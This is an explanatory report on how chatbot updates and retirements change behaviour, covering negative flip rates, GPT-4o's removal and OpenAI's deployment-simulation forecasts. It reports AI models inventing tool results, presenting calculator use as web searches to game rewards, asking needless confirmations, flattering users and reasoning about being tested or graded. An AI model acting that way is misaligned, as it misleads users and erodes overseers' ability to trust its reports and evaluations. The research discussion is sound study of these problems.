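- the dates, the plan, and the model and thinking time shown in the menu
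- whether they used Temporary Chat, custom instructions and search
- the exact prompts, the number of repeats and every answer in full

The saved answers matter most because other researchers can still use them to check the paper's scoring once the model is no longer available to produce new ones.

Studies that name a dated API snapshot are easier to repeat until the provider retires the snapshot. Another company may keep serving it, as Amazon's Bedrock did with Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic withdrew it. But this may not reproduce the original conditions. Abraham and Bucknall note, for example, that Azure adds content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. Resellers are riskier still. Miao and colleagues cite research that found some unofficial services made false claims about models.

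Researchers can also be tempted to generalise from API studies. A headline about "ChatGPT" can make a result for one API snapshot sound like a finding about the app, which the researchers did not test and which may do better or worse than the snapshot.

Which version of a chatbot had been tested became a public dispute in November 2026, when NPR reported on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, including one in ten of ChatGPT's and one in three of Claude's. Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web.

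Repeating the test on the web was the right response, but the strength of the evidence depends on the number of questions. By the formula above, detecting a fall in the error rate from 33% to 20% takes about 180 questions on each interface. With 30 or 40, the results could easily look comparable even if Claude's web version made far fewer mistakes. Voters use the app, so a test meant to warn them should start there and treat the API as an approximation that is easier to test.

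### Rules on disclosing changes

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date, give it to the EU's AI Office on request, and supply information to companies that build on their models. Most of this material needn't be public. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A code of practice adds detail on documentation and monitoring.

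According to Abraham and Bucknall, the European rules use terms such as "material" and "substantial" change without clearly defining when a company must disclose a change or test the model again. The European Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold based on computing power, which mainly concerns fine-tuning. Editing a system prompt uses no training computation, so it can't reach this threshold, however much it changes the answers.

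The researchers propose to attach duties to what changes in the product:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large fixed set of prompts move past a threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, safety filters, search, routing, tools or computing budget | Log the change publicly within a fixed period |

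The component trigger would have covered OpenAI's deliberate cuts to thinking time in early 2026. It would not have exposed the accidental cut to Extended any sooner, but regular drift tests might have. Those tests might also have caught the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 if their fixed prompts had covered people's plans and feelings as well as mathematics and code.

Abraham and Bucknall also want legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. They count six of the nine companies as having terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it. Only Cohere explicitly prohibits it. The other five, including OpenAI, restrict the use of their services to build competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall consider a barrier because a company might apply the restriction to benchmarking. That reading is debatable for a university that builds no products, but a researcher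 who depends on an API account may not want to risk losing it.

Companies can object that the triggers would cost money, lead to more audits and slow down repairs. The speed objection is weak for component changes, since a company could fix a fault overnight, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's system prompt, and log the fix the next day. Security is a better argument, because describing a new safety filter in detail could help people evade it. But a log could give the date and type of such a change without explaining how the filter works.

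If outsiders check a model with a fixed set of prompts, a company that knows the prompts can keep its answers to them steady while its other answers change. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the prompts or letting approved outsiders keep some of them secret, though they admit this would only reduce the problem.

The hardest choice is the threshold for drift. The cheapest detectors react to a single step of fine-tuning or to new server software, and with enough prompts, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. A rule that required a report of every such difference would make important changes hard to find among trivial ones. A workable threshold would have to specify how large a difference matters for a given behaviour, such as a rise in wrongful refusals from 2% to 4%. The thresholds in the proposal are only illustrations.

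## Why a better model can break what used to work

An update can raise a model's average score and still spoil answers that people were relying on. Researchers call each such case a negative flip, meaning that the old version got it right and the new one gets it wrong. For a set of *N* test prompts,

negative flip rate = (prompts the old version got right and the new version gets wrong) / *N*

Suppose a company tests two versions of a model on 1,000 prompts, and accuracy rises from 80% to 85%.

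| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 760 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 90 | 110 |

The update fixed 90 answers and broke 40, so the negative flip rate is 4%. Accuracy rose by only five points, but 13% of the prompts changed outcome.

The two averages are not enough to calculate the negative flip rate. The new version gets 150 prompts wrong, and the old one could have got anywhere from none to all of those right, so the rate could be anything from 0% to 15%. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, it would be about 12% (0.80 × 0.15).

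Existing users may care more about the 800 prompts that used to work, of which 5% broke. People tend to save prompts that work and discard the rest, so a user's collection may come entirely from the top row of the table. The old version scores 100% on that collection and the new one scores 95%, so the better model looks worse. If breaks occur at random, software that runs ten of those prompts in sequence has a 40% chance of having at least one broken step.

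### From image classifiers to chat models

The idea is older than ChatGPT. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) argues that people learn when to trust a system and when to check it. An update can make the system more accurate but its user less accurate, because new errors appear where the user has stopped checking. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan et al., 2021) counted negative flips, which are images that the old version of a classifier labeled correctly and the new version gets wrong, and trained new versions to avoid them.

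Language models have the same problem. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites two studies from 2024. Echterhoff and colleagues found that updated models got worse on individual cases even when overall performance improved. Ma, Yang and Kästner found that unannounced updates to hosted models often made existing prompts work less well.

OpenAI's release logs don't include flip rates, but published results are sometimes enough to estimate a minimum. In 2023, Chen and colleagues tested the March and June versions of GPT-4 on whether they could tell 500 primes from 500 composite numbers. If the primes gave the same results as in the original test, the March version got 488 of them right and the June version 12, so at least 476 answers went from right to wrong. Correct answers on composites rose from 352 to 499, so at least 147 went from wrong to right. Overall accuracy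 fell by 33 percentage points, but at least 62% of the answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. This is an extreme case, because GPT-4's default guess had switched from prime to composite.

The 2026 figures are harder to interpret. Gemini's two attempts at 12 mathematics tasks give a negative flip rate of 25%, but that is only three answers, and inconsistency alone could explain them. Zahran and colleagues changed only the date in the prompt, and 6.6% of answers changed outcome.

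A flip rate therefore needs a baseline. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each question right, two runs of the same version will show a negative flip rate of 9% (0.9 × 0.1). A tester should run the old version twice, count the flips between those runs, and attribute only the excess to the update.

### Why developers can't prevent every flip

In April 2025, Ted Sanders of OpenAI wrote about the possible retirement of o3-mini, a small reasoning model. He said it is "impossible to prevent regression on 100% use cases/prompts", especially when people have tuned their prompts to the older model's quirks (quoted in Willison, 2025).

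A model that follows instructions better can make a product worse. Suppose an old model rambles, so a company adds "Answer in one sentence" to its prompt. The old model ignores the instruction half the time and writes three useful sentences. A new model obeys it and leaves out a warning that customers needed.

The number of flips also doesn't measure how much harm they do. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a proposal for judging whole systems instead of single models, multiplies the probability of each kind of failure by the damage it does. If each of the 90 fixed answers in the example saves a dollar and each of the 40 broken ones costs ten, the more accurate version loses the company $310 per thousand requests. For harms that nobody can sensibly price, such as a severe clinical error, *RADE* sets a maximum probability, and gains elsewhere can't justify exceeding it. It also recommends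 testing behaviour again after every update.

### What API users can do

Developers can pin a snapshot by naming it in their software instead of an alias. OpenAI allowed this because, as it admitted in 2023, a new version may do worse at some tasks, according to a quotation in *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, a thread on its developer forum. Apidog's *Open AI (ChatGPT)*, a 2025 copy of OpenAI's API reference, tells developers to expect the same prompt to work differently between snapshots and recommends that they pin versions and run their own evaluations.

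Pinning isn't available for every model. In *Feature Request*, another forum thread, users asked for a dated snapshot of GPT-5's quick chat model so that published research wouldn't depend on a model that could change. One user got the best results from the alias gpt-5-chat-latest and couldn't reproduce them with GPT-5, which could be pinned. OpenAI's API *Changelog* shows the same arrangement a year later, when the alias chat-latest moved to a new snapshot on 7 October 2026.

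The next step is to build a regression set, a fixed collection of a user's own prompts with saved answers and a rule for judging each one. It should include prompts that the old version failed, because otherwise it can show only losses, not improvements. It should also cover each important kind of task separately. If an update breaks 4% of billing questions, the set needs about 74 billing questions for a 95% chance of catching at least one failure.

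OpenAI advises developers to run representative requests on both the old and new models before switching, and to compare the answers, speed and cost. Its own tool for such tests, Evals, was due to close on 30 November 2026, and OpenAI directed customers to Promptfoo instead. Developers who kept their regression sets in Evals had to move those as well.

Developers can compare two versions of a model only until the old one shuts down. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three for specialised variants, while preview models may get only about two weeks. It makes an exception for safety and legal compliance. On 11 June 2026, OpenAI gave six months' notice that GPT-5 would shut down on 11 December. On 14 October, however, it gave only three months' notice that two snapshots of GPT-4o, a model many businesses had built on, would shut down on 14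 January 2027. OpenAI's list of retirements doesn't include a reason for the shorter notice.

Companies that fine-tuned a model have fewer options. A fine-tuned model shuts down with its base model, so one based on GPT-4o mini will also stop on 14 January. OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs on its self-serve platform on 6 January. After that, a company that had trained the model to produce a particular format will have to get that format from another model through instructions, or switch to another provider.

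When a pinned model shuts down, software that still calls it fails completely, which is easy to spot. Make's *OpenAI*, a notice to customers of the automation service Make, warned that workflows using two of OpenAI's chat models would stop running after 10 August 2026. When an alias moves to a new snapshot instead, the workflow keeps running, so the customer may not discover broken answers for weeks.

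### A proposal to test updates before adopting them

Chishti and colleagues proposed in April 2026 that companies treat a model update like a new version of any other software component, and adopt it only after it passes their own tests. Their framework has three parts:

- a "production contract", which lists what the model must do and how often
- a set of test prompts, grouped by the kind of damage a failure would cause
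- a "compatibility gate", which compares each group's results with the contract and holds back the update for review if any group falls short

Their example is a programming assistant. The contract might require that database code pass more than 95% of its tests, that all output in JSON (a structured data format) be valid, and that no generated code violate security rules. Grouping by category matters because a gain in one category can hide a loss in another. If database code improves by ten points and JSON gets worse by five, the average rises, but every program that reads the JSON could fail.

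To test this, the researchers wrote 25 prompts on authentication, data checking and structured output. They entered them manually into the web versions of seven Claude models, three to five times each. Authentication and database functions stayed stable, while JSON tasks varied a lot. Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data, and Sonnet 4 wrote one program in JavaScript instead of Python. Some models added explanations when asked for only code.

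This shows that a small test built around a company's own needs can find differences that a general benchmark would miss, but not how often updates cause them. The researchers report no flip rates, and some of their comparisons are between small and large models rather than successive versions. They suspected a silent change when a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. But identical prompts also passed in one run and failed in another, so this may have been ordinary variation.

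The gate is still a proposal. The researchers chose their thresholds by intuition and say that nobody yet knows how to set them well. Strict limits work especially badly for a model whose output varies. If the old version produces valid JSON 99% of the time, it has only a 37% chance of passing 100 tests without an error, so a 100% rule would usually reject the version already in use. With only five runs, a version that fails 5% of the time has a 77% chance of passing. Companies could avoid some of these mistakes by putting the old version through the same gate. A gate also works only where the customer can refuse the update, which is possible with a pinned snapshot in the API but not with an alias or the ChatGPT app.

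### The removal and return of GPT-4o

Negative flips can only be counted when a prompt has a right answer. Many people rely on the way ChatGPT talks, and an update can make it worse for them even if every fact stays correct. An A/B test hides this loss, just as average accuracy hides negative flips. If 70% of users prefer the new version, it clearly wins the test, and the other 30% get a version they like less.

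In August 2025, OpenAI learned how strongly some users felt about losing older models. When GPT-5 reached an account, GPT-4o and several other models disappeared from it, and old conversations opened in GPT-5 instead. Willison (2025) noted that there was "no deprecation period at all". The router's failure on launch day also made GPT-5 look worse than it was. Sam Altman soon announced on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for Plus users and that OpenAI would watch how much people used it. On 12 August he wrote that it was back for all paying users and promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal.

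On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave users 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said it had brought the model back earlier because some subscribers preferred its warmth and needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming. It had since added controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

That percentage makes the group look smaller than it was. Fortune (2026) calculated that the figure could mean about 100,000 people a day. Only paying users could select GPT-4o, so the share of paying users who did so must have been higher. If one user in twenty paid, for example, that share would have been 2%.

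Some users who missed GPT-4o described a relationship with it. Fortune quotes a post in which one wrote about being told "I love you": "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it". Fortune also reports complaints that GPT-5.2 had extra guardrails that discouraged such attachments. The warmth controls couldn't replace GPT-4o for these users, because OpenAI had deliberately removed part of what they missed.

### How long later models lasted

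OpenAI had shaped GPT-5.1's personality partly in response to GPT-4o's fans, and it removed the model from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026. It automatically moved existing conversations to GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking or GPT-5.4 Pro. Someone who reopened a chat from February therefore got replies from a different model, which received the old model's messages as if they were its own. *Restore 5.1 in ChatGPT*, a forum post, accepted that OpenAI had to upgrade its models but objected to "turning 'upgrade' into 'replacement.'"

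GPT-5.5 followed on 14 October. According to Releasebot, OpenAI announced on 23 November that it aimed to retire GPT-5.6 Sol from the Chat tab, Work and Codex on 23 December. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna will stay in Work and Codex. By 24 November, fans were calling GPT-6.2 inferior, according to *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (Blake, 2026). The version of GPT-6.2 tuned for chat arrived only that day, so this was at best a first impression.

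The table shows each model's time in ChatGPT and, where OpenAI has set a shutdown date, how long a dated snapshot is available in the API.

| Model | In ChatGPT | Days in ChatGPT | Days from snapshot date to API shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 to 13 Feb 2026 | 641, less a few in August 2025 | 891 (August 2024 snapshot) |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 to 13 Feb 2026 | 190 | 491 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 Nov 2025 to 11 Mar 2026 | 119 | 504 |
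| GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr to 14 Oct 2026 | 174 | no date set |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 Jul to 23 Dec 2026 (planned) | 167 | no date set |

The last four models average just over five months in ChatGPT. A user could count on the same behaviour for even less time, since the version of GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary chats dates from 6 August and will have lasted 139 days. API customers get much longer with a model, and for GPT-5.1 they get more than four times as long as ChatGPT users.

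Custom GPTs have changed twice. When OpenAI retired their models in early 2026, it switched the GPTs to the closest GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4 equivalent, according to its article *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The builders' instructions stayed the same, but they had been written for a different model. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep GPT-4o in their custom GPTs until 3 April.

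OpenAI is now retiring custom GPTs. According to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*, affected Enterprise customers could start moving to plugins on 22 September 2026 and could no longer create custom GPTs from 26 October. Existing ones are due to stop working on 11 December, or on 11 February 2027 for customers with an approved delay. OpenAI advises customers to test the migrated plugins before then. An organisation with hundreds of custom GPTs has to find out who still uses each one, then repeat whatever checks it made when it built them.

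### Whether to keep old models

Every model OpenAI keeps in ChatGPT needs processors with its weights loaded, even when few people are using it. Servers cost less per request when they process many requests together, so an answer from an unpopular model costs more than one from a popular model. OpenAI says retiring models lets it concentrate on the ones most people use.

Old models also keep their known faults. VentureBeat reports the argument that GPT-4o's faults were reason enough to retire it. OpenAI could have trained it further to flatter people less, but that would have changed the manner its fans wanted to keep. People whose delusions GPT-4o encouraged might have been among the last to give up the model, so strong demand for it isn't good evidence that it was harmless.

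But each time OpenAI removes a model, people have to redo work on a date they didn't choose. A novelist loses a model whose style they had learned to steer, and a teacher has to recheck every saved exercise. People who had become attached to GPT-4o lost something that regression testing could not restore. Those who depended on it most were probably the least prepared to lose it suddenly.

The arguments for removal don't explain why individual subscribers got so little notice. OpenAI gave 90 days' notice for o3 and 30 days' for GPT-4.5, although neither model had GPT-4o's following. Enterprise and Edu customers can turn on some older models for a limited transition, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. OpenAI also kept GPT-4o running in business customers' custom GPTs for seven weeks after individuals lost it, so a shortage of processors can't be the whole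 reason. Safety is a better explanation, because people probably form attachments more often in private chats than in a company's tools. But OpenAI didn't mention GPT-4o's flattery when it announced the retirement.

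## Forecasting a new model's behaviour from real conversations

A developer can predict a large language model's training loss before training it. Training loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and it tends to fall along a smooth curve with more data and computing power. The developer can therefore train a few small models, fit a curve to their losses and extend it to the large model.

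Particular abilities and habits don't follow such a curve. Loss is an average over a lot of text, so it can fall as predicted while the model's skill at one task jumps, stalls or gets worse. Most of a chat model's manner also comes from post-training, which the pretraining curve doesn't cover, so OpenAI could have predicted GPT-5.5's loss perfectly without foreseeing the goblins.

Before releasing a model, OpenAI would like to know how often it will misbehave, for example how many of every 100,000 answers will misreport the model's work or help somebody plan a crime. In June 2026 it published a way to estimate such rates, called deployment simulation, in which an unreleased model answers messages that real people have already sent to an older one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and tests it on OpenAI's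 own models.

### The five steps

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with a model already in use. It keeps each conversation up to that message and removes the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next answer, under conditions as close as possible to those in ChatGPT.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI hasn't seen before.
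4. OpenAI adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the instructions for the model that grades the answers, and counts each kind. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After the release, the same grader counts the same kinds of misbehaviour in real conversations with the new model, and OpenAI compares the results with the forecasts.

Suppose someone sent GPT-5.2 five messages about a tax return. If OpenAI picks the third message, it gives GPT-5.4 the first three messages and GPT-5.2's first two replies, and GPT-5.4 writes its own third reply. The user's fourth message isn't useful because it responds to GPT-5.2's third reply, not GPT-5.4's.

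The method therefore tests one answer at a time, so it could miss a fault that builds up over several of the new model's own replies, such as the weakening of safeguards in long conversations. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the estimates.

### The design of OpenAI's test

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They removed identifying details and used only chats from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, Enterprise customers, API traffic and conversations with attached files. The study also didn't cover the Instant models, which free users got by default for much of this period.

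GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or inventing the result of a search. Flattery isn't on the list, although OpenAI's tests had missed it in April 2025.

For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the researchers made their forecasts after the real rates were available. The GPT-5.4 test was stricter. They registered forecasts and scoring rules in March 2026, around the time of the model's release, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April. They didn't look at the real rates, which came from the second and third weeks after release, until 21 April, so they couldn't have fitted the forecasts to the results. However, they made the scored forecasts more than six weeks after people had started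 using the model.

### Predicting the direction of a change

OpenAI already had a set of hard prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. It publishes each model's scores on these prompts in its system cards and uses them in launch decisions. The scores exaggerate how often models misbehave in ordinary use, but comparing two models' scores might still show whether a problem is growing.

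The set covers nine kinds of disallowed content, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these 13 cases, and the hard prompts did so in 7.

Three of the hard prompts' six misses were ties. No model in the comparison had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the scores stayed at zero and didn't indicate whether the real rate would rise or fall. Without the ties, the hard prompts predicted the direction of change correctly in seven cases out of ten. But the ties also show a weakness of fixed test sets, since the real rate of extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 answers with GPT-5.4 while the score stayed at zero.

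In the other 14 comparisons, where the real change was smaller, the simulation was right eight times and the hard prompts nine times, neither much better than the seven or so expected by chance.

### Predicting the rates

A simulation also gives an expected rate, which a developer can check after release. The table shows six of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 answers.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
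|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating as fact what its reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is the method's best result. GPT-5.4 misreported its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2 had, and the forecast was within 5% of the real rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across the releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10, that error means a forecast of 15 or 6.7.

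Forecasting that the new model will behave exactly like the old one takes much less work than running the simulation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates show that this no-change forecast is also off by a median factor of about 1.5. Its worst error is a factor of about 5, compared with 21 for the simulation.

### The test that the method failed

The researchers had registered a prediction that simulation would beat the no-change forecast for GPT-5.4. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the real count, then averaged the scores over the 20 categories. Simulation did better in 11 categories, but its average was slightly worse. If the two methods were equally good, simulation would get a result at least this favourable by luck about 66% of the time, so the test did not support the prediction.

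Three categories largely decided the average. Simulation gained a great deal on tool results, lost about as much on false statements of fact, and lost more on calculator hacking. The score for false statements had also contained a copying error. The researchers had registered GPT-5.2's rate as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look far worse than it was. With that error, the 66% would have been 20%, still well above the usual 5% limit.

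OpenAI argues that large changes matter most for a launch decision. Simulation was closer to the actual rate than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where GPT-5.4's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But the no-change forecast is by definition wrong by at least that factor in all 11, and nobody knows before release which categories will change that much.

Before release, a developer can see only the changes that the simulation predicts. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 had eight behaviours becoming at least 1.5 times more or less common than their real rates in GPT-5.2, and five of the eight moved in the predicted direction. OpenAI can do better by comparing simulations of the new and old models, because some errors affect both and cancel out.

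The evidence that simulation beats hard prompts at predicting rates is stronger, but not conclusive. For the March forecasts, chance alone would have produced an advantage at least as large 13% of the time. For the April forecasts the figure was 0.6%, but it rose to 4.7% after the researchers corrected a mistake that had weakened the hard prompts. They made the correction after seeing the results, so they don't present the 4.7% figure as confirmation.

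The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92% success rate for large changes but omitted the failed test and the 21-fold error. Readers could easily conclude that the method was more dependable than it had proved.

### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool as a calculator but acts as though it had searched the web. This first appeared in GPT-5.1 Thinking. Suppose a user asks for 18% of 2,450. The model enters the calculation in the browser tool, gets 441 and presents the step as a search. The answer is correct and would pass an arithmetic test, but the user may believe the model consulted a source.

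*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 had learned to use search superficially. OpenAI classes the habit as reward hacking, which suggests that training rewarded use of the search tool without checking whether the search had contributed anything. Entering a sum into the tool would have been an easy way to earn that reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) calls the behaviour "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", so the model may have done it partly to avoid finding and citing sources.

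When the researchers had GPT-5.1 answer old conversations, the automated audit found calculator hacking. This is good evidence that old conversations can reveal a new model's faults, because an older model had handled the same conversations without calculator hacking. OpenAI could have found the problem before releasing GPT-5.1 if it had run the audit then. But calculator hacking was fairly common in GPT-5.1, and it was the only new kind of misbehaviour the researchers knew of in these releases, so this one success doesn't show how well the audit finds less common faults.

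The forecast for GPT-5.4 was then badly wrong about the same behaviour. It predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, less than a sixth of GPT-5.2's rate, but the actual rate rose to 35.2, more than three times GPT-5.2's.

### Errors from an unfaithful test environment

A forecast can go wrong because people send the new model different messages, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in ChatGPT. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' messages again after its release. The model and the messages were the same as in real use, so any difference in rates beyond chance had to come from the test conditions.

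The two errors multiply:

forecast / real rate = (effect of test conditions) × (effect of older conversations)

The two errors can cancel, so a forecast may be right by luck if the test conditions halve a rate and the older conversations double it. For GPT-5.4, the older conversations changed rates by a factor of at most about 2.5. They can explain only a small part of the 21-fold error on calculator hacking, so the test conditions must have lowered that rate at least eightfold.

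The researchers suspect that most of this error arose because they generated the simulated answers with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT, a problem they have since fixed. The explanation fits calculator hacking well, since the behaviour depends on how the model uses its browser tool. It is also fairly encouraging for the method, because engineers can make a test environment more realistic but can't obtain messages that users haven't written yet.

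Still, OpenAI can't check the conditions for a new model until that model has real users. Before release, it can only check them on the previous model, and the new model may use its tools in ways that expose a different flaw in the simulation.

Programming agents are harder to simulate because they may use tools hundreds of times in one task. Repeating an old task on live systems is unsafe because the agent might cause the harms the forecast is meant to prevent, such as deleting files or leaking data. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, with access to the original task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of online services.

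They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. A judge model compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is about the same as guessing.

### Variation within one deployment

The same data include weekly rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. In the median category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in ChatGPT than between that model and the next. In the categories with the largest changes, the rate varied more between models.

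These figures don't show that changing the model matters less than the passage of time, because OpenAI was also changing other parts of the product. For example, OpenAI cut GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning time on 10 January, partway through the GPT-5.2 sample, which runs from 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026. Updates to the system prompt can also change the model's behaviour. Users' messages change too, since students write about different things in exam weeks and holidays.

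Chance adds further variation. The GPT-5.2 sample has about 200,000 conversations, or roughly 27,000 a week. If a misbehaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 answers and each conversation contributes one answer, a week's sample will contain about three cases. The count could double the next week even if neither the model nor its users changed.

Williams and colleagues conclude that the most recent conversations may give better forecasts than their own sample, which was spread over months. The variation is another reason for outsiders to repeat a test over several weeks before attributing a difference to a new model.

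### Whether the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than with a real user. In a March 2026 post, OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o3 became more aware of tests during reinforcement learning, before it had any safety training. In tests of its conduct, the share of answers in which it reasoned about being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

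The post also describes a broader habit called metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor its work. A metagaming model may still behave well, but its good behaviour could depend on believing that someone is watching.

Williams and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each conversation and judge whether it was a test. They also searched the original model's reasoning for signs that it was aware of being tested.

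| Source of the conversation | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions a test of the model's conduct | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| AIME, a mathematics exam | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The judge recognised nearly every traditional test, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests seemed to come from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

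The first column shows whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it thinks about being tested while working. GPT-5.2 hardly ever did so on the mathematics exam, but it often reasoned about being in a test during the tests for scheming, and a monitoring model judged that this sometimes influenced its decisions. Test awareness is therefore a more serious problem for tests of honesty than for tests of mathematics.

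Simulation clearly avoids most of these cues. But the comparison doesn't include OpenAI's own hard prompts, which also come from real conversations and probably look just as natural. Simulation has a large advantage over artificial tests, but it may have little or none over the tests OpenAI already used for disallowed content.

GPT-5.2 also mentioned tests somewhat less often in simulations than in real use. In the comments on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, someone suggested that such remarks were prompted by tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that had changed since the model last read it, and that this explained the lower rate in simulations. If so, the rate is lower partly because simulations contain fewer of these surprises than real use.

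### Failures too rare to sample

A random sample can reveal a fault only if the fault occurs in it. Suppose a dangerous failure happens once in 10 million conversations and OpenAI simulates one million. The chance that the sample contains no case at all is

(1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.905

or about 90%. OpenAI would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of including even one, and the audit would still have to notice it. In actual use the failure wouldn't be rare at all. If each of ChatGPT's billion weekly users had only one conversation a week, it would happen about 100 times a week.

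OpenAI estimates that its experiments couldn't measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues also audited about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour, but could rule out only those that occurred more than about once in 35,000 answers. This assumes that the audit catches every kind with at least ten cases in the sample.

They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling afterwards. Suppose all the failures in the example occur in the 1% of conversations that concern one sensitive subject. The failure rate there is one in 100,000, so a million conversations on that subject should contain about ten failures. Dividing the measured rate by 100 gives the rate across all conversations.

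Forecasting from real conversations works only if the developer knows what to look for. It also can't reveal a failure that depends on a new ability, because nobody has yet written the messages that would trigger it. OpenAI therefore still needs people who try to make a model fail.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's test because they don't have its private conversations. The nearest public equivalent is WildChat, a collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024. Users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing that their conversations could be published without their names.

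OpenAI's researchers had newer models answer about 100,000 of these chats and compared the results with real rates in ChatGPT. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

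Sheahan and Carroll describe the limits of the old data. About two thirds of the conversations they used contain no more than two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. For six kinds of misbehaviour related to tools and longer tasks, forecast errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Calculator hacking is one of the six, yet GPT-5.1 did it about as often in WildChat conversations as in real use.

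Outside testers also can't see a model's full reasoning, which OpenAI's grader uses to judge honesty. When the researchers hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for the honesty categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, which could be due to chance. Outside testers face a more serious problem because most would have to use the API, whereas the researchers ran these tests with ChatGPT's full software and safeguards. The published errors may therefore be smaller than an independent tester should expect.

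WildChat may be more useful for comparing companies, which can't share private conversations with one another. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to check the responses for any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing alignment in invented scenarios. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

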